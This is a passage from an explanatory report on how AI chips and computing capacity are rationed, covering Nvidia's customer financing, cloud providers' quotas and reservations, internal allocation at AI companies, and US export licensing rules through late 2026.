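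Nvidia took part in a record 129 venture deals over the past year, up from 49 in 2023, and those deals made up 27% of the value of all venture deals worldwide. But Huang and Kress began to question the returns about a month after they announced a financing programme in July. Nvidia reduced its commitment to OpenAI's Ohio campus in August, after Kress became sceptical, and had paused some other deals by the end of that month.

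In October Huang told the heads of neoclouds in Berlin that they should make their customers pay upfront. According to people who heard him or learned of his remarks, he said they weren't charging enough and that he didn't need them: "I could just give all this capacity to Elon!" The remark may have been a joke or a negotiating tactic, but a supplier that really served customers first in, first out could not give everyone's chips to Musk. Even as a joke, it gives a neocloud that depends on Nvidia for both chips and loans a reason to do what Huang wants.

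### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned amid reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. Nvidia made Kress interim chief executive and said it expected no interruption to its customer commitments. Days after its chair had said the board did not intend to bring Huang back, the board voted unanimously to do so (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Kress returned to serving only as finance chief.

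During those 11 days the press expected Kress, who was already wary of some of Huang's deals, to cut back Nvidia's financing. But Huang had begun the cutback himself, so it will probably continue now that both are back in their old jobs. Less financing will make it harder for small clouds to get chips, even if the queue doesn't change. Requiring upfront payment would similarly make it harder for most startups to rent chips from clouds, because they can't pay a year's rent in advance as well-funded AI labs can.

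Nvidia may be making lasting changes to how it vets customers. Its board has set up a committee of independent directors to oversee trade compliance and national security risks, and the company is adding a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence. Their main concern is chips reaching China. Buyers outside the United States may face longer checks before Nvidia accepts their orders.

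The episode also exposed a weakness in Nvidia's allocation policy, which exists mainly in Huang's interviews. When he left, customers had no document they could check to see whether the same rules still applied. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported that AMD's chips were already winning over customers and that his departure would likely speed up the shift.

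### How AMD, Google and Amazon place their chips

AMD also sells accelerators to other companies, but it has had to work harder than Nvidia to win large customers. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs up to six gigawatts of AMD chips and as AMD's share price rises. Nvidia, by contrast, invests in its customers and receives shares in return. Both arrangements give a large developer a financial tie to its supplier and a claim on future chips that a small developer could not negotiate.

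Google designs its TPUs, and Amazon its Trainium chips, mainly for its own data centres. Outside developers usually rent the chips through the companies' clouds, so each company has to divide its chips between its own products and paying customers. This is especially awkward for Google, because it can't use the TPUs it rents to Anthropic for Gemini, which competes with Anthropic's Claude.

Anthropic's history shows how a supplier's early investment can affect whose compute an AI lab uses. Huang told Patel that when Anthropic was starting out, it needed billions of dollars from a supplier, because no venture capital firm would invest $5 billion to $10 billion in an AI lab. Google and Amazon invested, and in return Anthropic used their compute. Nvidia could not make such an investment then, and Huang said he had not understood that the labs had no other options. He called this his mistake and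 promised not to repeat it. By April 2026 Anthropic had a deal with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPUs.

Nvidia lost much of the business of one of the industry's largest customers because its competitors could offer funding along with chips and it could not. This helps explain its later investments in AI labs. A developer choosing its first supplier may care more about who will finance it than about who has the best chip or the shortest wait.

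Huang said in April that Anthropic was "a unique instance, not a trend", and that without it TPUs and Trainium would not be growing at all. He also doubted that customers save much by having their own chips designed, putting profit margins at about 65% on such chips and about 70% on Nvidia's. At those margins, a custom chip with the same production cost would be only about 14% cheaper. But a few months later, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, he told his own finance team that the big cloud providers planned to use other chips.

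## How cloud providers and AI companies ration computing capacity

Most AI developers rent chips from a cloud provider rather than buying them from Nvidia. The three largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. They can't sell an unused GPU-hour later, so they offer their machines on terms ranging from a few minutes to six years. How long a customer waits depends largely on which terms it can accept.

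### Ways to ration rented chips

A quota limits how many machines of one type a customer may run at once. New accounts usually start with a low limit for GPUs, sometimes zero, and have to apply for more. Quotas stop one customer from taking all the capacity, and they favour established customers whose spending and usage the provider already knows. But a quota doesn't guarantee capacity, so a customer with a quota of 100 GPUs can still find that none are available.

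A customer can secure supply by reserving machines for several years and paying for them whether or not it uses them. Microsoft (2026) told investors in January that many of the GPUs it was buying were already under contract for most of their useful life, and that some of its largest customers had contracted GPUs for their entire useful life. Microsoft spreads the cost of a server over six years, so a GPU it installs in 2026 under a full-life contract may not be available to anyone else until 2032. These contracts protect Microsoft from a slump in demand, but customers whose needs arise later have to wait for new machines.

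Amazon also sells its own Trainium chips this way. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* reports more than $225 billion in customer commitments, with the third generation nearly fully subscribed.

Customers who need a cluster for only a few weeks can book one in advance. Under AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, a customer can reserve up to 64 machines in one block, starting up to eight weeks ahead, and can hold at most 256 machines on any date. The larger of AWS's two H100 machines has eight GPUs, so a customer that books only those can hold up to 2,048 GPUs. A block lasts one to 14 days, or a multiple of seven days up to 182, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*. Vantage, which sells cloud-cost software, says the price moves with supply and demand. The customer pays the full price upfront and can't cancel.

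Capacity Blocks combine two of the allocation rules described earlier, since the moving price is a mild form of selling to the highest bidder and the ceiling works like the uniform rule's cap. AWS counts every account in a customer's organisation toward the ceiling, so a customer can't get around it by opening a second account, although setting up a second company might work. The ban on cancelling discourages customers from booking more than they need. Capacity Blocks are most useful to a start-up with cash and a fixed date, which can get hundreds of GPUs without a three-year contract. They do little for a company that serves users all day, because AWS shuts down whatever is still running when the block ends.

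Google's Dynamic Workload Scheduler has two modes. In calendar mode, a customer picks a start date and a period of one to 90 days. Customers can see when TPUs are free up to 120 days ahead, but Google has to approve each request, according to Google Cloud's *Request a short-term reservation using calendar mode*. In flex-start mode, a customer requests machines for up to seven days. If a region has run out of GPUs, Google queues the request instead of rejecting it, then starts the whole cluster at once, according to Google Cloud's *Use Dynamic Workload Scheduler*. A simultaneous start matters because a training job written for 100 GPUs can't begin with 60.

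A training job waits in the flex-start queue for up to one day by default, or indefinitely if the customer prefers, according to Google Cloud's *Schedule training jobs based on resource availability*. Customers who accept the wait pay up to 53% less, according to Google Cloud's *Run a small batch workload with GPUs and flex-start provisioning mode*. This resembles the ranked contracts that Wilson studied, in which customers who can tolerate a delay buy a lower place in the line. Flex-start suits a university group refining a model, but not a company that needs chips immediately because its website has just become popular.

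All three providers also sell idle machines as spot capacity, at a large discount, but they can take the machines back after a brief warning. AWS gives two minutes and Google gives 30 seconds. Spot capacity suits work that can stop and restart, such as processing a large archive overnight. In a shortage, spot customers are the first to lose their machines, while customers with reservations are barely affected.

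A customer's location also affects what it can get, because providers manage capacity by region and some customers must keep their data in one country. In late 2025 Microsoft was restricting new Azure subscriptions in Northern Virginia and Texas and expected to continue through the first half of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Forecasts Show Data Center Crunch Persisting Into 2026* (2025). That kept room for existing customers to grow and sent new ones elsewhere. AWS customers can book blocks of H100s and H200s in Europe, but they can book the two main kinds of Blackwell machine only in the United States, India and South Korea, so a German hospital that has to keep patient records in Europe can't get the newest chips this way at any price.

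Providers also raise prices, but new and renewing customers pay most of the increase because those with older multi-year contracts generally keep their old rates. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said in July that newer contracts reflected the higher cost of components.

### What providers said about customers they could not serve

Amazon was the most explicit about its shortage. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in the company's 2026 letter to shareholders that AWS had "capacity constraints that yield unserved demand". Two large customers had asked to buy all of the year's capacity on Graviton, Amazon's ordinary processor, and the company could not agree. This refusal was a form of rationing, since selling to those two would have left nothing for other Graviton customers.

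In July Jassy raised Amazon's 2026 investment budget from $200 billion to $220 billion, an increase Fortune attributes to higher memory costs. He said the company would still not meet all of that year's demand. CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* reports that he expected another shortfall in 2027 and called the demand already in hand for 2028 "striking". Bishop's *Amazon earnings preview* (2026) reports that by October AWS had sold its capacity for the rest of the year and most of the next.

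Jassy had a reason to stress unmet demand. Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than it brought in over the 12 months to September (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), and a full order book is the best defence of that spending. Still, AWS's sales grew 39% in the latest quarter, the fastest rate in nearly five years, and signed bookings are better evidence of demand than forecasts because customers have to pay for them. However, a customer that fears a shortage may book more than it will use, and Jassy spoke before rents on multi-year GPU leases fell in November.

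Microsoft (2026) reported in July that demand still exceeded its capacity, although it had added another gigawatt in the quarter. Hood said that when engineers got more work out of existing machines, Microsoft sold the extra capacity within the same quarter. This is stronger evidence of a shortage than rapid growth is, because a company with unsold machines would gain nothing from such improvements.

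Google treats shortages as routine in its instructions to customers, and its documentation covers what happens during a regional "stockout". According to CFOtech, the company advised customers in August 2026 to reserve machines for predictable needs, such as a product launch, and to set up automatic fallbacks for sudden spikes in demand. Customers who follow this advice reserve earlier than they otherwise would, which leaves fewer machines for those who can't predict their needs.

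### When the provider needs the chips itself

A cloud provider that also sells AI products competes with its customers for its own machines. Hood said in January that Microsoft's GPUs go first to its own Copilot assistants for office work and programming, then to its research and development teams, with the remainder going to Azure customers. She said Azure would have grown more than 40%, rather than the reported 39%, if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters.

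A point of growth was worth roughly $180 million of Azure revenue a quarter, and Hood gave only a lower limit. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, defended the choice by saying the company wanted the most valuable mix of customers over the long term, not the largest possible cloud business. A Copilot subscriber may stay for many years and buy other Microsoft software.

Some Azure customers are worse off than in an ordinary queue because Microsoft serves its own competing product first, as when a start-up rents GPUs from Azure to run a coding assistant that competes with GitHub Copilot. This priority was still in place in July. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*, relays a Business Insider report that executives described Copilot as being served before Azure customers, while the company raised its cloud sales targets by 30%. Azure customers still received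 substantial capacity, since Azure grew 43% in the quarter that ended in June. But Microsoft did not update its figures on how it splits capacity between its own products and its biggest customers, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), so an Azure customer can't tell whether its share is shrinking.

Cloud providers' investments in AI companies create a second conflict. Microsoft owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon has also invested in Anthropic. Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on Anthropic in the June quarter. Suppose a provider can rent a cluster for $100 million a year either to a start-up or to an AI lab in which it owns 10%. If the extra compute raises the lab's value by $300 million, the provider's stake gains $30 million. The start-up would have to pay $130 million for the provider to do equally well.

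Amazon has promised OpenAI about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027, and Anthropic up to five gigawatts over current and future generations of the chip. Together that is up to about seven gigawatts, compared with the 3.9 gigawatts AWS added for all its customers in 2025. The two labs might have won these deals even if Amazon had not invested in them, because few other companies can use or pay for so much capacity, so it is hard to tell whether Amazon favoured them or they were simply the largest buyers. Either way, smaller developers on AWS must compete for the remaining capacity.

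Nadella has criticised providers that depend on a few giant buyers. In October he said that "four customers who buy a lot of capacity" could produce a few quarters of growth, but "that's not a business" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). He would still take large deals at the right price. Nine months earlier, OpenAI alone had made up about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of signed contracts, or roughly $280 billion. Microsoft has been diversifying since then, and all of the backlog's growth in the June quarter came from customers other than AI labs. That should make it less dependent on OpenAI, though much of the new business is office software, which needs far fewer GPUs per dollar.

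### Neoclouds and their tenants

Neoclouds have fewer products of their own to reserve capacity for, so they mostly ration by contract. Under the standard take-or-pay contract, the tenant pays for capacity every month even if the machines sit idle. Neoclouds like these contracts because they buy chips with borrowed money and lenders want guaranteed income.

Suppose a cluster costs a neocloud $50 million a year, including loan repayments. An AI lab offers $60 million a year for five years, payable whether or not it uses the machines. Small customers would pay a total of $90 million a year if they filled the cluster, but they sign for only a few months at a time. The neocloud earns more from them than from the lab if occupancy averages more than two-thirds over the five years, and loses money if it averages less than about 56%. A cautious bank would lend against the lab's contract but might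 refuse to lend against the short ones, so the lab gets the cluster even though it pays a third less than small customers would at full occupancy.

CoreWeave built its business on a few well-funded AI labs that want very large, uniform clusters for training and have engineers who can run their own software, according to the technology blog Interconnected. The blog estimates that 95% of companies don't want what CoreWeave sells or couldn't make good use of it. Nebius serves a mix of labs, start-ups and corporate AI teams on shorter commitments. A small buyer may therefore fail to get space at CoreWeave both because there is a queue and because the service is designed for other customers.

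In a severe shortage, a neocloud can expect its cluster to stay full even on short contracts. In August 2026 both companies told investors that short contracts at high prices were attractive, while AWS was seeking longer ones, according to Deep News' *Flexible Commitments vs. Long-Term Deals*. That spring, CoreWeave had raised its minimum contract to three years. The two policies are consistent if CoreWeave wanted long commitments from most tenants and kept a little capacity for customers who would pay high prices for a few months.

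Small buyers are left with these expensive short contracts and the hyperscalers' blocks, queues and spot machines. They can also rent capacity from over-committed tenants, and some AI start-ups were trying to sublet theirs in late 2026. A tenant that sublets also decides who gets capacity, and the neocloud that owns the machines may not know who is using them unless the lease requires the tenant to tell it.

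### Rationing inside companies

An AI company that has secured chips still has to divide them among its teams. Prices rarely help because the teams are all spending the same company's money, so managers have to judge which projects should get the chips.

Amazon's retail business adopted a formal system for deciding which projects get GPUs. Business Insider reported in 2025 that, after shortages delayed projects in 2024, the division required teams to support their GPU requests with data, scored the requests partly on expected financial return per GPU, and could take chips back from lower-priority projects. One of its stated principles was that GPUs were too valuable to hand out first come, first served. Scoring on financial return puts exploratory research and accident prevention at a disadvantage, because their financial benefits are harder to forecast.

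Teams can exaggerate their expected returns, just as buyers exaggerate their orders. Unlike an outside supplier, a company can check later whether the project earned what the team promised and whether the GPUs were busy.

At OpenAI, the decisions seem to depend more on people. Greg Brockman, its president, has called allocating GPUs "pain and suffering" (Goldman, 2026, *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*). He has described a two-stage process in which senior leaders divide the GPUs between research and products, and the heads of research then divide their share among projects. The first stage is harder because a GPU that answers users earns money today, while one that trains a new model might earn much more in a year, or nothing. Safety research competes in the second stage with projects meant to produce a more capable model.

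Even Nvidia runs short of its own chips. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads its applied deep learning research, told Goldman in April 2026 that his team's main complaint was that it wanted higher limits. He said that when he asks for more GPUs, Huang tells him "those are sold". Nvidia puts outside customers before its own researchers, the reverse of Microsoft's order. The difference makes commercial sense because Nvidia makes nearly all its money by selling chips and has promised to honour its orders, while Microsoft can earn more by running some of its GPUs for Copilot than by renting them out.

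Catanzaro's account also shows how a team improves its place in an internal queue. His group builds Nemotron, a family of models that anyone can download, and he presents it as part of Nvidia's future rather than a science project. He said Nemotron had received more attention in the previous six months. Once colleagues understand why the work matters, he said, better storytelling, closer collaboration and more support follow. Many internal allocations probably depend on this kind of persuasion, which favours teams whose leaders have access to the chief executive. The one good effect of the shortage, in Catanzaro's view, was that it pushed the team to make its models more efficient.

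### Limits on paying users

Finally, AI companies ration compute among the users of their products. Most subscriptions charge a flat monthly fee, so an extra request uses the company's compute without adding to the user's bill. A programmer who runs several AI agents all night can use hundreds of times as much compute as someone who asks a few questions a day, for the same fee.

AI companies therefore cap usage. In August 2025, Anthropic added weekly limits to its Claude subscriptions, on top of limits that reset every five hours, and expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. This is another uniform rule, and heavy users can again get around it by opening several accounts. Anthropic cited account sharing and the reselling of access among its reasons for the change.

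The alternative is to charge by use, as GitHub, which Microsoft owns, began doing for its Copilot in June 2026. GitHub Copilot's revenue rose more than 60% from one quarter to the next, and its profit margins improved. Microsoft is extending usage-based billing to its office assistant for small businesses, with a default limit of 4,000 credits per user a month from 1 December. The limit does more to prevent surprise bills than to ration chips, because customers can raise it and pay for more. Usage-based billing shifts the shortage from the heaviest users, who go short under a capped flat fee, to those with the smallest budgets. For example, a student who needs a coding agent as much as a bank does will have to stop using it while the bank continues.

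### Which tools ask what the compute is for

A safety condition would need information about the customer's work, and providers differ a great deal in how much they collect when they allocate.

| Tool | What the allocator learns | Is purpose part of the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Quota increase | Account history, machine type, region | Often, as a short explanation |
| AWS Capacity Block | Machine type, number, dates, region | No |
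| Google calendar mode | Type, number, dates | Possibly, since Google approves each request |
| Google flex-start queue | Type, number, duration, longest wait | No |
| Spot capacity | Type, number | No |
| Multi-year or take-or-pay contract | Identity, finances, cluster design | Partly, through negotiation |
| Allocation inside a company | The project and its expected benefit | Yes, in detail |
| User limits | Amount of use | No |

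A project's purpose matters most when companies allocate computing capacity internally, although they usually consider what the project will earn. In a multi-year contract, the provider can tell roughly what the tenant plans to do from the cluster's design, because training needs thousands of chips on one fast network, while a cluster that answers users can be spread over several sites. The design doesn't show which model the tenant is training or how the tenant tests it. AI companies can see what users type, and many screen it for misuse, but their subscription limits are based only on the amount of use.

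The tools that small buyers use require the least information from customers, yet AWS's limit on how much a customer can book is fairly high. A customer that rented 2,048 H100s for the maximum 182 days and got about a third of their peak speed would perform roughly 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses a systemic risk. The H100s would cost about $25 million to $30 million at October's rents. Finding that many free at once would be difficult in a shortage, but AWS's booking rules would not require the customer to explain what it was training.

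## How governments ration chips through licences and priority orders

A customer in Malaysia may be first in Nvidia's queue, with its building finished and its money ready, and still get no chips until the US government grants an export licence, a permit to send a controlled product to a particular buyer abroad. Governments can also move some buyers ahead of others at home, though they do this much less often for chips.

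### How a licence allocates chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences. Its rules also cover accelerators that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because TSMC uses American technology to make them. The exporter names the buyer, the final user and the intended use in its application. BIS and other departments can approve the application, approve it with conditions or refuse it.

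BIS can ration chips without setting a quota. It decides which destination countries require a licence and which orders are exempt, and it announces how it will judge applications. An applicant should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial" but has a real chance under case-by-case review.

When BIS sets quantities, it measures them in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP there is the same.

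### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for rationing accelerators worldwide. The table gives its main limits, from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). China and other "countries of concern" remained almost entirely shut out.

| Buyer | Limit, in advanced GPUs |
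|---|---|
| Buyers in 18 close allies | None |
| Small orders from most other countries | About 1,700, with no licence needed |
| Authorised companies from allied countries | 7% of their worldwide capacity in any one other country |
| Authorised companies from elsewhere | 320,000 over two years |
| All other buyers in a country, together | 50,000 |
| The same, if their government signs an agreement with the US | 100,000 |

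The cap of 50,000 applied a version of the uniform rule to countries instead of customers. India and Switzerland were both outside the group of 18, so they had the same cap, although India has about 160 times as many people. Within a country, the cap worked more like first come, first served. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the bureau would count exports against each country's allocation from 1 January 2025 and publish the running total. A company that saw the total approaching the cap would have had a reason to apply early, even if it wasn't ready for the chips.

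The exemption for small orders had a cap that buyers could have evaded, as with other caps, by splitting a purchase among several companies. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in an archive of AI policy documents, gives the cap as 26.9 million TPP a year for each final recipient. Thirty companies that each bought 1,700 GPUs would have got 51,000 in total, more than their country's whole quota, without using any of that quota. Officials would have needed to know whether the 30 companies were really separate.

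A company could also get an allocation separate from its country's quota by becoming an authorised user. To qualify, it had to meet security standards covering its ownership, staff, supply chain and protection against hacking, including FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the programme under which American agencies approve cloud services. A company that wanted 100,000 GPUs in a country capped at 50,000 had almost no other way to get them, so it would have been worth spending a lot on security. The US government was offering more chips to customers with better practices, and a safety condition would work the same way.

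The rule also aimed to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and allied countries. It controlled exports of the weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model) of advanced closed models, and set storage standards to keep adversaries from stealing them.

Companies had 120 days to comply with most of the rule. In May 2025, just before that period ended, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, after protests from the industry and American allies. The country caps were therefore never enforced, and nobody knows how buyers would have behaved under them.

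### Investment as a condition

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with one country at a time. During the president's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the White House announced that the United Arab Emirates would invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. In October, Bloomberg reported that the first licences for Nvidia chips had followed an Emirati plan to match them dollar for dollar with investment in the United States. In November, the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, with security and reporting requirements.

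A one-for-one condition raises the cost of the chips but doesn't double it, because the buyer keeps what it invests in. Suppose a company wants $10 billion of chips and must put another $10 billion into American data centres. If those return 8% a year and its best alternative would return 10%, the condition costs it $200 million a year. It will accept as long as the chips are worth that much more to it than what it could buy without a licence. In effect, the US government collects part of the scarcity rent that Nvidia leaves its customers.

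In March 2026, Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters on a draft that would have turned these deals into a general system. Licences would have been needed almost everywhere, including in allied countries that the Diffusion Rule had exempted, and the conditions would have become stricter as orders grew:

- Fewer than 1,000 chips: a licence might still be needed. To be exempt, the exporter would have to monitor the chips and the buyer would have to run software that stopped them being linked to others in a cluster.
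- Up to 100,000 chips: the buyer's government would have to give assurances to the US government.
- Up to 200,000 chips: American export officials might also visit the site.
- 200,000 chips or more: the buyer's country might have to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

Saif Khan, who worked on national security in the Biden administration, told Reuters that the rule could help stop chips reaching China. But he thought its requirements were too broad and said they raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security. The Commerce Department confirmed that officials were discussing new rules and said the rules would be modelled on the Gulf agreements, in which both countries agreed to invest in the United States.

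BIS dropped the draft's tiers from the rule it issued in November, which added licence requirements for five countries without asking any of them for investment. Officials can still ask for an investment wherever a licence is needed, including in the Gulf, because they can refuse the application.

### The terms for selling H200s to China

China was the main target of American chip controls from October 2022, and until the end of 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed licence applications to sell advanced accelerators to Chinese buyers with a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within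 those limits, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips exceed them.

Several of the conditions concern which customers get chips first. The exporter must certify that selling to China will not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States, "taking into account normal lead times". It must also certify that the sales will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

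Exporters would find it difficult to comply honestly in a shortage. The H200 and Blackwell come from the same family of TSMC production lines, so wafers used for one can displace wafers for the other. The condition on foundry capacity does not mention memory, the scarcest input in 2026, although memory used in H200s for China could still delay American orders. The phrase about lead times also gives the exporter some room, because if customers normally wait a year, an American buyer who waits a year would not count as delayed.

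Another condition caps the total computing power of each chip model sold to China and Macau at half of what American customers have received of that model since its launch. If American customers have received 1.2 million H200s, up to 600,000 can be sold to China and Macau. The quota grows only while Americans keep buying the chip, and they mostly stop once a better one is available. A chip designed specially for China could not qualify, because it would have no American sales.

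The remaining conditions are about who will use the chips and how:

- The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons uses.
- The customer must describe its physical security and the checks it makes on its own customers, and the exporter must list any users in China and seven other places who will rent the chips remotely.
- A customer that rents the chips out must not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone the licence application did not name, unless BIS agrees.
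- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application says.

Chips made in Taiwan enter the United States for testing before they go to China. *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a post by the data-centre services company Introl, says the sales are subject to a 25% tariff, which would bring the US government $7,500 on a $30,000 chip.

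The terms proved hard to meet, and Alper and Nellis reported in March that they were holding up shipments and might lead China not to buy. Chinese companies turned to less powerful products, but Nvidia was rationing those too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, which relays a Bloomberg report from November 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others had ordered $70 billion of the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation GPU. Nvidia was expected to deliver roughly 1% of that over the next few months. At $11,000 each, that is around 64,000 of the 6.4 million or so GPUs ordered.

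Earlier reports put the same orders at $35 billion. The doubling could be order inflation, or real demand in a country that can't get better chips. Either way, a product that American rules allow into China is still scarce there, because permission to buy doesn't move a customer up Nvidia's queue.

### The rule of November 2026

American law had long treated buying a chip and renting one differently. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. BIS reaffirmed the position in 2014. Since November 2023, it has required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the company's data centre is. BIS reminded exporters of this requirement in May in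 its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese company in Malaysia therefore needed a licence to buy H100s but could rent them from a Malaysian firm without one.

A new rule meant to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips came into force on 19 November 2026 (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Days earlier, Huang had resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

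#### The control on data centres

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule does not forbid renting. It covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, a list of more than 20 that includes China, Iran and North Korea. Under export law, a supplier that is aware something is highly probable counts as knowing it, so it can't protect itself by declining to ask.

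"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU machines. The Diffusion Rule's figures are consistent with this conversion, since 26.9 million TPP divided by 1,700 GPUs is about 15,800 each. A Blackwell GPU has a TPP of roughly 36,000 to 40,000, so about 300 to 330 of them reach the limit. Nvidia sells them in racks of 72, so a fifth rack would exceed it.

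A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of the leading AI companies. Running at a third of its peak speed, it would still perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. At that rate, it would take around 15 months to reach 10²⁵, the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share work and data as one. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres without needing a licence. It could answer users' questions from all ten but would struggle to train one large model across them. The threshold thus restricts training much more than everyday use, which fits the stated aim.

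Purpose also matters because the rule exempts recommendation systems, which choose the products or videos to show a user, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its tenant is running, information that AWS does not require from a customer who books a block of 2,000 GPUs.

The control also applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre that served only Brazilian banks begins renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, the change of use can itself require a licence, even if the present owner had nothing to do with the original export. Building the chips into a foreign product does not avoid the control either. Export law normally ignores American parts that make up a small share of a foreign machine's value, but this control has no such allowance.

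Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027, a 90-day period, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may face "future export restrictions". BIS would be punishing them by withholding future chips, much as Porsche threatened to withhold cars from its dealers.

Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of past rentals significant but contestable, so operators can't be sure that earlier contracts are safe. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and the firm expects the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites to be key issues.

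#### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It restores the licence requirements that applied to a longer list of countries before the Diffusion Rule.

The licence requirement for the five countries exempts buyers headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries, as long as the exporter reports the transactions, which Stan says happens monthly. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company and an American one each want 5,000 GPUs for neighbouring sites in Johor. The American company can order at once, but the Malaysian one has to wait for a licence and could lose further months because Nvidia serves other customers when a buyer isn't ready. Although the rule sets no quota for either company, it will probably shift chips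 in those countries towards American clouds.

Under the exclusion, an American company's location in Johor does not trigger a licence requirement, but its supplier still needs a licence if the chips will go into a data centre that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

Foundries face new limits too. Under an earlier rule, foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless BIS has approved or authorised its designer, or they can show that it isn't one. The November rule narrows the ways they can show this, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. TSMC may therefore need more evidence before it will make a chip for a small designer in Singapore, whatever the designer's place in the queue for wafers.

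#### Who wrote it, and the response

The new rule formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, 18 months after officials stopped enforcing it. BIS (2026) announced that the new rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The unusual wording suggests that the bureau did not want to be held responsible for the text, though it still has to rule on the applications.

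The Commerce Department threatened to impose import restrictions and further licence rules on countries that tolerate evasion, and to blacklist companies. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The rule may already have affected supply, if it is the order 财联社 blamed for part of the November surplus.

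### Orders that change the queue

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the American president make a supplier serve a particular customer at home, which export licensing can't do. Congress has to renew the Act every few years. The government places a "rated" order for goods that national defence requires, and the supplier generally has to accept it and fill it before ordinary orders. The supplier passes the rating on to its own suppliers, who must do the same. BIS runs this system for industrial goods, and the military uses it routinely. During the pandemic the government also used the Act to obtain ventilators and vaccine supplies.

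Suppose Nvidia ships 10,000 accelerators a quarter and customers A, B and C are waiting in that order for 10,000 each. A rated order for 4,000 arrives. A gets 6,000 in the first quarter and the rest in the second, which pushes 4,000 of B's chips into the third quarter and 4,000 of C's into the fourth. Each customer receives 40% of its order three months late. The Act protects Nvidia from claims for damages if it misses a contract date for this reason, so the customers bear any losses from the delay.

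The president can also allocate materials. To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, however, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market. Neither power applies to TSMC's plants in Taiwan, so the government could make Nvidia fill government orders for finished accelerators first, but could not order TSMC to make more there.

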